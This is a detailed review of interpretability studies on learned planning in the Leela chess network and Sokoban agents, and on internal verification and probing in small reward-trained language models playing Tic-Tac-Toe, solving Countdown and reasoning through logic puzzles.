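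Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain how these visits become training targets. If 600 of 800 visits go to one move, 150 to another and 50 to a third, the targets are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. Training lowers the cross-entropy between these targets and the policy, and the value output is trained on the game's final result. The targets depend on positions many moves ahead but contain only one number for each immediate move. The policy network has to match the result of a long search in one pass, without receiving the lines the search explored.

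In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran the policy network alone, once per position, because any look-ahead found in the whole engine could come from the search program. The network still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. A move's final score depends only on the vectors at the piece's starting and destination squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

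### Future moves inside Leela

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They removed puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple patterns might be enough to solve them. They also removed puzzles that Leela itself failed, since there was no reason to expect the network to represent the best line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

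This filtering favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The results below were weaker for puzzles where the two moves landed on different squares.

For activation patching, the researchers altered each board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece. They kept alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that patching would pick out whatever Leela computes and the weaker network doesn't. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square and layer at a time. They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move:

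log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

In the early layers, the altered square necessarily mattered most, because it is the only difference between the two inputs. In the late layers, it was the landing square of the first move, which feeds directly into that move's score. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move stood out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than these three averaged only 0.55 (from 50% to 37%). The researchers are unsure why the opponent's reply had no comparable effect.

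Information about the third move has to reach the first move's square to affect the choice. Each attention block contains several heads, parallel units that copy information between squares. One of Leela's 360 heads, L12H12, often copies from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this can't be the network's only route.

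Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers blocked these heads from reading the third move's landing square, except for the connection back to the square the piece came from. They tested puzzles whose best lines were longer than three moves, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

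Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. The probe is bilinear, meaning that it scores a pair of vectors instead of one:

score of square y = (U × vector at y) · (V × vector at the first move's landing square) + c

U and V are learned matrices, c is a learned constant, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right 15% of the time, so neither the probe nor the raw position accounts for the result. The 92% applies only to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so it does not show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

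### Longer lines and rival moves

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play to its third move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square mattered in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move seems near the limit of the network's look-ahead, because patching its landing square had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than the same kind of probe on a random network.

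Cruz also sorted the puzzles by whether their moves land on the same squares. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move lands elsewhere, as in the g6 example. When the first three moves land on three different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate. The same arrangement of squares tended to produce similar effects at moves 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, although some groups of puzzles did not fit. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different points in the line.

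To look for rival lines, Cruz needed positions where Leela split most of its probability between two first moves and predicted how each would continue with fairly high confidence. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This would be expected if the network were comparing the two continuations, but when two moves share most of the probability, lowering one also tends to raise the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that later moves in both lines affect the choice of first move, but weaker evidence that the network compares their outcomes. The groups Cruz plotted were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz leaves open whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

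### Solutions that disappear before the output

A network could look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues tested for this with a logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations into the network's output stage to show which move the network would choose at that layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. In another 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters, the final output was right.

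They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these "forgotten" puzzles. Patching, attention and probes all gave the same general pattern as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects from the interventions. The correct moves were mostly forceful, with 87.3% of the puzzles involving a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network chose a quiet move instead, one that was neither a check nor a capture. Yet in 97.0% of them, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose.

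Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safer features of a position, such as king safety, over aggressive ones. Steering the activations against this preference led the network to solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The search targets don't explain the preference, because they would put almost all their weight on the solution in these positions. The shift probably helps in most games, though. In a tournament between layers, using the complete network instead of stopping one layer earlier raised the rating from 1,670 to 2,268. Most forgotten solutions also disappear in the last feed-forward block.

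### Sokoban by reward alone

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of 1.29 million parameters using only rewards from the game: +10 for finishing a level, +1 for placing a box on a target, −1 for removing one and −0.1 for every step. The training was model-free, meaning the network was given no simulator of the game or search program, and it had no labels for the best moves.

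The network is recurrent, so it carries its activations from one step to the next. It passes them through its three layers three times before each action. Like Leela, it has separate activations for every square. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a similar agent and tested whether each square's activations predict the direction from which the agent will next enter the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The possible labels included "never", and the correct ones were based on what the agent went on to do.

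Linear probes reading the 32 activations at a single square far outperformed probes reading the raw board. This baseline was rather weak, because in the main comparison its input was at most a 3-by-3 patch, while the activations can combine information from the whole board. The probes are more impressive for how far ahead they predict. In the agent trained by Taufeeque and colleagues, a box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

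Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. This table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route with these vectors and with random vectors of similar size.

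| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, and the 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, each rotated and reflected. Even so, the agent carried out a specific plan that the researchers had written into its activations. Getting an agent to do this is a more demanding test than making it play worse.

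Success rates were lower on standard difficult levels, where Taufeeque and colleagues managed to change a box's direction 49.3% of the time on average. The rate was 82.5% when they counted a success in any of the three other directions that did not obviously ruin the level. For the agent's own direction, the rates were 7.1% and 20.7%, so the agent seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes. It also usually returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped interfering.

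### Time to think

If the network improves a plan step by step, extra computation should help. Researchers can test this by holding the agent still while the network keeps processing the same board. Six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and they helped more on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it tended to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

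When Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 more passes through the layers, the plan decoded by the probes became a better match for what the agent later did. In many levels, the plan seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some, the agent dropped a blocked route for a longer one.

The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps in these circles with ordinary steps at the same stage of other levels. The plan was less accurate at the start of a circle, with an F1 score of 51%, than at the matched steps, where it was 68%. It then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The researchers conclude that the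 agent has learned to pace to gain time for computation, though they accept that some circles are accidental.

Bush and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the network saved during early training. Versions whose plans were easier to decode gained more from thinking steps. This fits the idea that the stored plans cause the benefit, but the correlation can't establish it because many abilities improve together early in training. The interventions are much better evidence that the plans cause the benefit.

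### Reading the plan from the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan in the agent from the 2024 study. The agent's activations form 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. A high number in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. They inspected the channels and classified 59 as path channels, which store the movements of boxes or the agent. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

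Editing the box-movement channels changed the next action in 86.3% of trials, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For agent movement, editing the channels changed it in 53.2% of trials, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the probes also put weight on channels that predict a move without causing it.

They then looked at the kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies around every square. Some kernels start a path next to a box or a target, and others extend it by one square. In this idealised example, a box on square 1 has to reach a target on square 7, so the finished plan is to push it right from each of squares 1 to 6.

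| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | | → |
| 1 | → | → | | | → | → |
| 2 | → | → | → | → | → | → |

Extending the path from both ends takes two rounds, while extending it from the box alone would take five. Other kernels turn a path in a new direction, but their weights are smaller, so the path tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative activations that travel back along the path and erase it, and another route can then replace it. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

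Forcing the negative activations to be positive tests this account of backtracking. On one 20-by-20 level, the altered network planned a route through a wall. In a larger test, the change stopped a path from fading in 85.1% of cases in channels that store distant moves, but only 48.9% in channels for the next ten or so steps. Negative values have other uses in the short-term channels, which may explain the lower figure.

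The weights also explain the agent's preference for short routes. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. It does not seem to store a route's length. When the researchers started the network with two half-built routes that each needed two more squares, it chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one.

### A weight change for larger levels

The network trained only on 10-by-10 levels, and its output layer doesn't work on larger boards. When a small probe chose the actions in place of that layer, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but none larger. It failed on larger levels because activations in the path channels faded as a path grew longer, so the ends of the path never met.

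Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of a maze-like level that it had previously solved at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. (Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but their appendix reports these results for 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The fix follows from the proposed mechanism, so its success is good evidence for that mechanism, although the researchers tested the fix on only a few types of level.

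### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Leela | Sokoban agents | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Landing square of the third move, 92% accuracy | Box moves 50 steps ahead, at least 90% | The network holds information about later moves |
| Intervention | Disrupting the third move's square lowers the odds of the right first move | Writing in a longer route makes the agent follow it | That information affects play |
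| Reading the mechanism | Some heads that link the squares of earlier and later moves | Kernels that start, extend, erase and choose between paths | The network computes the plan in a particular way |

The Sokoban account is the most detailed, and Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. But they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. Whether the process counts as search is also debatable. In 2024 they defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best, and they concluded with low confidence that the agent does not do this. The 2025 work shows competing paths, but the one with the stronger activation wins, and activation strength only partly tracks how good a path is.

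Leela was trained on targets from a search program and the Sokoban agents only on rewards, yet both kinds of network contain information about later moves and use it. A network can therefore learn to plan without search-derived targets. The effect of adding such targets is unknown, because the networks also differ in design, size and game. A fairer comparison would train the same network design on the same game twice, once on visit counts and once on results alone.

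Win rate could not have established these findings. A network could solve the g6 puzzle by working out the checkmate on h4, or by relying on a learned pattern that knight sacrifices near a king often succeed when a rook is nearby. Removing puzzles that a weaker network can solve makes it less likely that simple patterns explain the success, but a larger network can also store more complex patterns. The score can also understate what a network computes, because it treats a forgotten puzzle, which an earlier layer solved but the final layer did not, the same as one that no layer solved. In Sokoban, a high solve rate on 10-by-10 levels did not show that plans would fade on longer routes.

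Both games also make internal evidence of looking ahead unusually easy to find. Each square has its own activations, so researchers knew where to look for a future move, and they could use the rules to check whether it was a good one. This is harder in a language model, which has no fixed place for a step it has not yet written.

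## Language models rewarded by a solver or an answer checker

Unlike the chess and Sokoban networks, a language model has to read the board and write its move as text. Two studies looked inside small language models trained by reward on tasks that a program can fully solve or check. In the first, training seems mostly to have rearranged information already in the prompt. The second found a working internal check on the model's own answers.

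### Tic-Tac-Toe with a perfect solver

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three models to play Tic-Tac-Toe: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Only 5,478 boards can occur in the game, so a program can find the best move on every one by minimax. Minimax plays out every continuation and scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the move that is best for them. On this board, X moves next:

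| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | | O | X |
| **Middle** | X | | X |
| **Bottom** | O | | O |

| X's move | O's best reply | Outcome | Score for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | None, the game is over | X completes the middle row | +1 |
| Bottom centre | Centre | Draw | 0 |
| Top left | Bottom centre | O completes the bottom row | −1 |

If X plays bottom centre, O could blunder by replying top left, but minimax scores the move by O's best reply, so the label for this board is the centre square. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) points out that an exact score for every position makes it possible to identify a losing early move before the game ends.

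The models trained with GRPO on one board at a time. They wrote their reasoning between tags, then a number for their move. The reward gave equal weight to the format, the legality of the move and whether it was the best one, and did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Some runs started from the original model, and others from a version that had first learned to make legal moves.

Rotating and reflecting a board gives up to eight versions of the same position, so Nagar and Tan split the boards in two ways. The random split put 80% of boards in the training set, which included at least one rotated or reflected version of every test board. The symmetry-controlled split kept all versions of a position in the same set, so no test position appeared in training in any orientation.

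### What the models learned to do

These are the best-move accuracies at each model's best checkpoint. The untrained models had to use the same answer template, so learning the format can't explain the gains.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on best moves only | Trained on legal moves first | The same, with an ASCII board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.0% | 71.6% | 75.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.4% | 34.6% | 42.1% | 37.3% |
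| Llama 3.2-1B | 8.0% | 10.4% | 27.3% | 22.6% |

Learning to make legal moves probably explains much of the improvement in the two weaker models. On boards with at least five legal moves, picking a legal move at random would give a best move 39.2% of the time. The trained 0.5B model chose a best move on 33.3% of these boards and the Llama model on 32.3%. Only the 1.5B model, at 63.6%, did better than random legal play. It recognised 97.8% of finished games by its first checkpoint, while its choice of moves improved gradually.

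The usual prompt described the board in words. Drawing the board with text characters (ASCII) cut the 1.5B model's accuracy by 25 points, while replacing X and O with random characters cut it by only about 5. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model relies on the wording and does not understand the board independently of its format. Some of what it learned still carried over to ASCII boards, since the untrained model scored only 12.2% on them.

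A player who understood the game's symmetry would make corresponding moves on a board and its rotation. The 1.5B model did this for 56.7% of pairs from positions it had trained on and 57.7% of pairs from unseen positions. When each board had only one best move, a perfect player would make corresponding moves 100% of the time, and the model did so 60.5% of the time in the random split.

This is still more agreement than unrelated answers would give. On test boards with a single best move, the model found it 62.1% of the time. If its answers to the two versions were unrelated, both would be right in about 39% of pairs and both wrong in 14%, so they could agree in at most 53%. The model may have learned a little about symmetry, or some positions may be hard in every orientation.

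Memorising individual boards doesn't explain the score either, because with the symmetry-controlled split, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 72.9% on training boards and 71.9% on unseen ones. In complete games, the trained model never forfeited by making an illegal move, whereas the untrained model forfeited 121 of 160 games. A perfect player never loses at Tic-Tac-Toe, but the trained model lost 84 of its 154 games, mostly against much stronger commercial models.

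### What changed in the activations

At successive checkpoints, Nagar and Tan recorded the activations at the last prompt token, before the model had written any reasoning. They encoded these with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on general web text and rebuilt the activations from selected groups of features. They then plotted the boards in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. To measure how well a property of the board separated the points along the plot's main axis, they used the F-statistic:

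F = [variation between groups / (groups − 1)] / [variation within groups / (boards − groups)]

Variation here means a sum of squared differences. If three boards with X to move sit at 1, 2 and 3 on the axis and three with O to move sit at 7, 8 and 9, F is 54. If the positions are 1, 2 and 9 for X and 3, 7 and 8 for O, it is only 0.46. These are the values at layer 12 of the 1.5B model:

| Property | Before training | Midway | After training |
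|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 366 | 316 |
| Stage of the game (early, middle or late) | 274 | 1,686 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation (such as a forced win or a need to block) | 82 | 181 | 194 |
| Symmetry group | 26 | 9 | 12 |

Training seems to have made the stage of the game far more prominent in this layer and the turn far less prominent. The turn was prominent again in later layers, with an F-statistic of 5,379 at layer 18.

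Nagar and Tan also trained probes directly on the raw activations. These probes could already identify the turn and the stage of the game perfectly before training. In the 1.5B model, the AUROC for the strategic situation was 0.686 before training and 0.684 afterwards, and it stayed similarly flat in the other two models. The 1.5B model therefore became far better at choosing moves without any measurable increase in strategic information at this point in the text. Nagar and Tan conclude that training changed which information dominates the activations without adding or removing any.

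### Weak points in the analysis

The dramatic changes in F depend on t-SNE. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot can't reliably show how strongly the original data cluster. For each point, t-SNE turns the squared distance d² to every other point into a weight and divides by the total:

weight of a neighbour = exp(−d² / 2σ²) / sum of the same term over all other points

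Here σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term by exp(−C / 2σ²), which cancels in the division. Distances of 1 and 2, which differ by a factor of two, therefore produce the same weights as distances of 10.05 and 10.20, which differ by less than 2% but whose squares are both larger by 100. So a 17-fold fall in F on such a plot is a poor guide to how far apart the groups are in the network.

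Nagar and Tan's own check without t-SNE supports only half of the pattern. They took the direction along which the raw activations varied most and measured how much of that variation each property explained. After training, the share for turn fell from 0.151 to 0.062, but the share for the stage of the game stayed near 0.20. By this measure, the stage of the game was already more prominent than turn before training.

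The SAEs were deliberately trained on general text, because an SAE trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe may learn features that reflect the boards more than the model. But an SAE trained on web pages could lack a feature for a fork, a move that creates two winning threats at once. The probes on raw activations, which avoid this problem, also showed no growth in strategic information.

The choice of labels is harder to defend, because a model could find the best square without sorting boards into categories such as "must block" and "guaranteed win". Jenner and colleagues probed the chess network for the square of a particular future move. A similar probe for the best square in Tic-Tac-Toe would test more directly whether the model had worked out its move before it started writing.

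Nagar and Tan also tested 5,000 boards that can't occur in a legal game, such as one with many more Xs than Os. Probes separated these from legal boards perfectly, but the model still played ordinary moves on them. It had not been trained to flag such boards, so its moves show little about whether it has learned the rules.

### Where the model settles on a move

For activation patching, Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces. Each board had a single best move, and the two best moves were different. The researchers copied activations from one board into a run on the other at the position where the model writes its answer. These are the numbers of runs in which the model played the best move for the board that supplied the activations:

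| Intervention | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No patch | 10 |
| Patch from the paired board at layer 25 of 28 | 66 |
| Patch from an unrelated board | 12 |

Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 left the model's behaviour unchanged. Without a patch, the model found the best move for the board in its prompt 72 times, so copying its choice could not have done much better than 66. The model seems to have largely settled on its move by layer 25, but a patch so near the output can't show how it chose that move.

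The result for unrelated boards is harder to explain. If the copied vector simply contained a chosen move, copying it from any board should have transferred that move. The last few layers may still compare the move with the board in the prompt, for example to rule out an occupied square.

The researchers also steered the model with the direction that separates X's turns from O's, but this never made it write a move for the other player. So the change in how prominently layer 12 represents whose turn it is may have little to do with the improvement in play.

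The written reasoning doesn't settle the matter. On the example board above, the model correctly chose the centre but claimed that this would win along a diagonal, though O already held one of that diagonal's corners. Nagar and Tan give another trace, in which the model plans a move for O "to force a win", as an example of attempted look-ahead. The plan depends on X replying on a square that X already occupies. X also has two ways to win on the next turn and O can block only one, so both of O's legal moves lose and either would count as optimal.

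### A Countdown model that marks its own attempts

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a task in which the model visibly checks its work. In Countdown, it must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with one reward for a correct final answer and another for format, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. (Their settings include a critic, a second network that predicts rewards, which GRPO does without.)

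Asked to make 28 from the numbers 20, 14 and 40, the trained model wrote out several attempts. It marked 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 as "(not 28)" and later marked 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 as "(this works)". Training had made its output so uniform that every attempt ended with one of these two labels. This let the researchers read its activations just before each label.

Lee and colleagues first worked backwards from the model's verdict. Linear probes predicted it, usually with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. This is weaker evidence than the probes for correctness in general models, because the label was the word the model was about to write. Lee and colleagues then used the probes to find the feed-forward output vectors in each layer that were most closely aligned with the probe's directions for success and failure.

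When active, some of these vectors make words such as "success" and "correct" more likely, and others favour words for "failed" or "not enough", often in Chinese. Switching off the first group lowered the model's probability of starting the verdict "this works" from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures). That was still the most likely verdict, so these vectors contribute to the check but don't determine its result.

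The researchers then worked forwards from the prompt. If the model compares each result with the target, some attention heads should attend to the target number just before the verdict. Of the 576 heads, 33 gave it at least 10% of their attention when an attempt was correct. Most of the 33 were in the first half of the network, while the readable success vectors were mostly in the second half.

To link the two, Lee and colleagues used the network's weights to calculate how strongly each head's output would activate the success vectors. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one by one until the model stopped accepting correct answers, which took only three heads, all in layer 17. In a test on 300 problems the model had originally solved and marked as correct, switching off either these three or all 33 made it reject its correct solutions almost every time and keep trying other combinations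 indefinitely. The success vectors' activations mostly fell to near zero or below, as expected if the heads normally activate them.

This is good evidence that the heads are necessary for the check in this model. They are probably only part of it, since other ways of ranking heads produced different sets that also stopped the check, including a set of eight. The base model had a similar check before reward training. Given five worked examples, it could do the task in the same format, and switching off the 33 heads disrupted its verdicts too. Switching off the three heads had less effect there, so training may have concentrated an existing check in fewer heads.

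The result was less clear in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Switching off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads usually made it reject a correct attempt at first, but it then corrected itself and accepted the answer. Another part of the model could apparently repeat the check.

### What the Countdown check compares

The check Lee and colleagues found seems to compare the result the model has just written with the target, without redoing the arithmetic. In the example above, the model also wrote that 40 − 14 − 20 equals −10. The correct result is 6, so its verdict of "not 28" was still right. If it had mistakenly written 28, these heads would probably have helped it accept that result.

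Other small models also seem to check numbers by matching them. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four instruction-tuned models with up to 3.8 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-1.5B. To detect arithmetic errors, the models relied heavily on attention heads that superficially compare the numbers in a solution. The comparison happens mainly in the middle layers, but most of the arithmetic happens in higher layers, so the correct result is computed too late to be compared. Adding activations from higher layers to lower ones greatly improved error detection.

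Even on Countdown, reward training doesn't always produce useful checking. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning had shrunk to a single equation. With a target of 406, it wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406 and gave this as its answer, although the left side equals 504.

### Task, size or method

Both main findings involve a check that relies on information in the prompt. The Countdown check needs the target, and the Tic-Tac-Toe model was quick to recognise a finished game, which can be read directly from the board. Choosing the best move is harder because the prompt contains no answer to compare it with. The model has to consider possible replies or learn patterns that make this unnecessary.

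Model size is a less convincing explanation, although the Countdown model has twice as many parameters as the largest Tic-Tac-Toe model. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models become much better at judging their own solutions when explicitly trained to do so. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), checking and revising steps improved accuracy in all but the smallest models, which had 1 million parameters.

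Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, 2025) used GRPO to train larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on chess puzzles. The reward came from a chess network that estimated the chance of winning after each move. This often worked better than rewarding only the best move, but accuracy levelled off at 25–30%. The chess network itself solved 95.4% of such puzzles.

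Before this training, none of the models could correctly write out the board after one to five given moves. Hwang and colleagues suggest that reward alone can't make up for this lack of basic chess knowledge. Their evidence fits this explanation, but the test was strict, since a single misplaced piece would make the answer wrong.

Training examples also affect whether a model's written reasoning matches its answer. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chess in two ways before applying reinforcement learning. One version learned to name the single best move, and the other learned to write out the best line of four to six moves, counting each player's turn as one. After reinforcement learning, they played about equally well, but the first version's reasoning often didn't match its move, while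 the second's was consistent. The task and model size were the same, so neither can explain the difference. Nagar and Tan's models also learned from single best moves, which may have done little to encourage working through replies in writing.

The most important difference between the two main studies is probably where in the text they measured the model's activations. Lee and colleagues read them just after the model had written an attempt and was about to judge it. Nagar and Tan applied their SAEs and probes to the last token of the prompt, before the model had made an attempt. They acknowledge that this would miss anything the model works out while writing its reasoning. Measuring there would probably also have missed the Countdown check, because the model had not yet produced a result to compare with the target.

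Researchers could test this by reading the Tic-Tac-Toe model's activations each time its reasoning mentions a possible move, and probing for whether minimax scores that move as a win, draw or loss. If the probe improved with training and beat a probe that used only the text, the first study would have missed a relevant change by probing too early. To test the role of the task, they could replace the Countdown target with a condition such as "make a prime number", so that the model could no longer recognise a correct answer just by matching it to a given number.

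## How internal states change while a model writes out its reasoning

Nagar and Tan probed their Tic-Tac-Toe models before the models had written anything, and found that training had not increased the strategic information they could detect. Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning as State Transition*, report a similar gap between what a probe can detect and what a model can answer in logic and mathematics. They then continued probing as the models wrote. All seven models in their main comparison are from the Qwen2.5-7B family.

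### A probe that carries a question

One of their tasks is the Zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in each of a row of houses. The residents differ in attributes such as name, pet and favourite flower. A puzzle with five houses and five residents allows 25 yes-or-no questions of the form "Does Alice live in house 1?". An ordinary linear probe's only input is the model's state at the end of the puzzle, so there is no way to specify which of these questions it should answer.

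Zhang and colleagues therefore used a V-probe, which adds a compressed version of the question after the puzzle, consisting of the words "House 1" and "alice" set between new marker tokens. They froze all the network's layers and trained only the vectors for the markers, a small change to the model's table of input vectors, and a linear classifier that reads the final layer at the last marker. The table change has rank 4, so every word's vector can shift only along combinations of the same four directions. They measured representation quality by the classifier's accuracy on new puzzles.

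Because the markers pass through every layer, the network can work on the question before the classifier reads the result. The V-probe therefore measures what the network can compute in a single pass, which may be more than it had stored after reading the puzzle. The trainable part might also learn to solve some of the task by itself. Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that it can't do much. For true-or-false questions with random labels,

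expected training accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √( (ln 2 / 2) × P / N )

where P is the number of bits the trainable part can hold and N is the number of training examples. With the 20,000 examples they used for Zebra puzzles, this rules out perfect accuracy only if P is below about 14,400 bits. The classifier alone has over 7,000 weights and the change to the input table has many more, so the proof is not very reassuring.

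Their other check, which applies the same probe to a network with random weights, is more useful. This table gives accuracy in per cent. MuseD is a task about chains of statements such as "All S are Q", and MATH consists of competition problems.

| Task | Always guessing the commonest answer | Random weights | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, true-false, hardest | 50.00 | 52.20 | 60.25 |
| Zebra, multiple choice, easiest | 40.00 | 43.25 | 78.90 |
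| MATH, true-false | 50.00 | 53.70 | 64.90 |
| MuseD, multiple choice, easiest | 25.00 | 57.24 | 100.00 |

On Zebra and MATH, the random network stayed within four points of guessing, so the probe's accuracy there depends on what the base model learned. MuseD is an exception that the paper does not discuss. In its two easier versions, the conclusion depends on every premise and can contain "not" only if a premise does. A probe could probably pick the right answer from the four options by checking whether "not" and "there exists" appear anywhere in the premises, so the base model's perfect score on these versions is weak evidence that it can follow a chain of deductions in one pass.

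### What training adds before the first word

For each task, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the base model's result from the best result among the other six models. They did this once for the probe, before the model had written anything, and once for the model's written answers.

| Task | Probing gain (points) | Generation gain (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, true-false, hardest | 2.05 | 30.05 | 0.07 |
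| Zebra, multiple choice, medium | 1.60 | 33.20 | 0.05 |
| MuseD, true-false, hardest | 3.56 | 19.96 | 0.18 |
| MATH, true-false | 10.75 | 49.05 | 0.22 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 12.05 | 54.25 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the probe's accuracy rose by at most 2.05 points, from 60.25% to 62.30%, while the accuracy of written answers rose by 30.05 points. The gain before writing was therefore about 7% as large as the gain after it. The smaller gain may be partly luck, because it comes from the best of six models on 2,000 test questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't come mainly from a better internal state when the model first reads the question.

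On MATH, however, the gains of 10.75 and 12.05 points, though less than a quarter of the gains in written answers, are well above the 5 points that the paper calls typical. They may come from extra pre-training on mathematics rather than from reasoning training, since five of the six other models either are or descend from a version of Qwen that had this pre-training.

The generation gains also reflect more than better reasoning. Accuracy on the MATH multiple-choice questions rose by 54.25 points, so the base model scored at most 45.75%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. The base model must often have failed to give an answer that the checking program could read. Learning to answer in the expected form raises the generation score without adding anything for the probe to detect. This may also be why written answers improved by 32.15 points on multiple-choice questions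 from HaluEval, which tests factual knowledge and needs little reasoning.

On 10 of the 16 tasks, a probe reading a model's internal states could be more accurate than the model's written answers. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of ability that the model doesn't fully use. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same task, while the model answered without that training.

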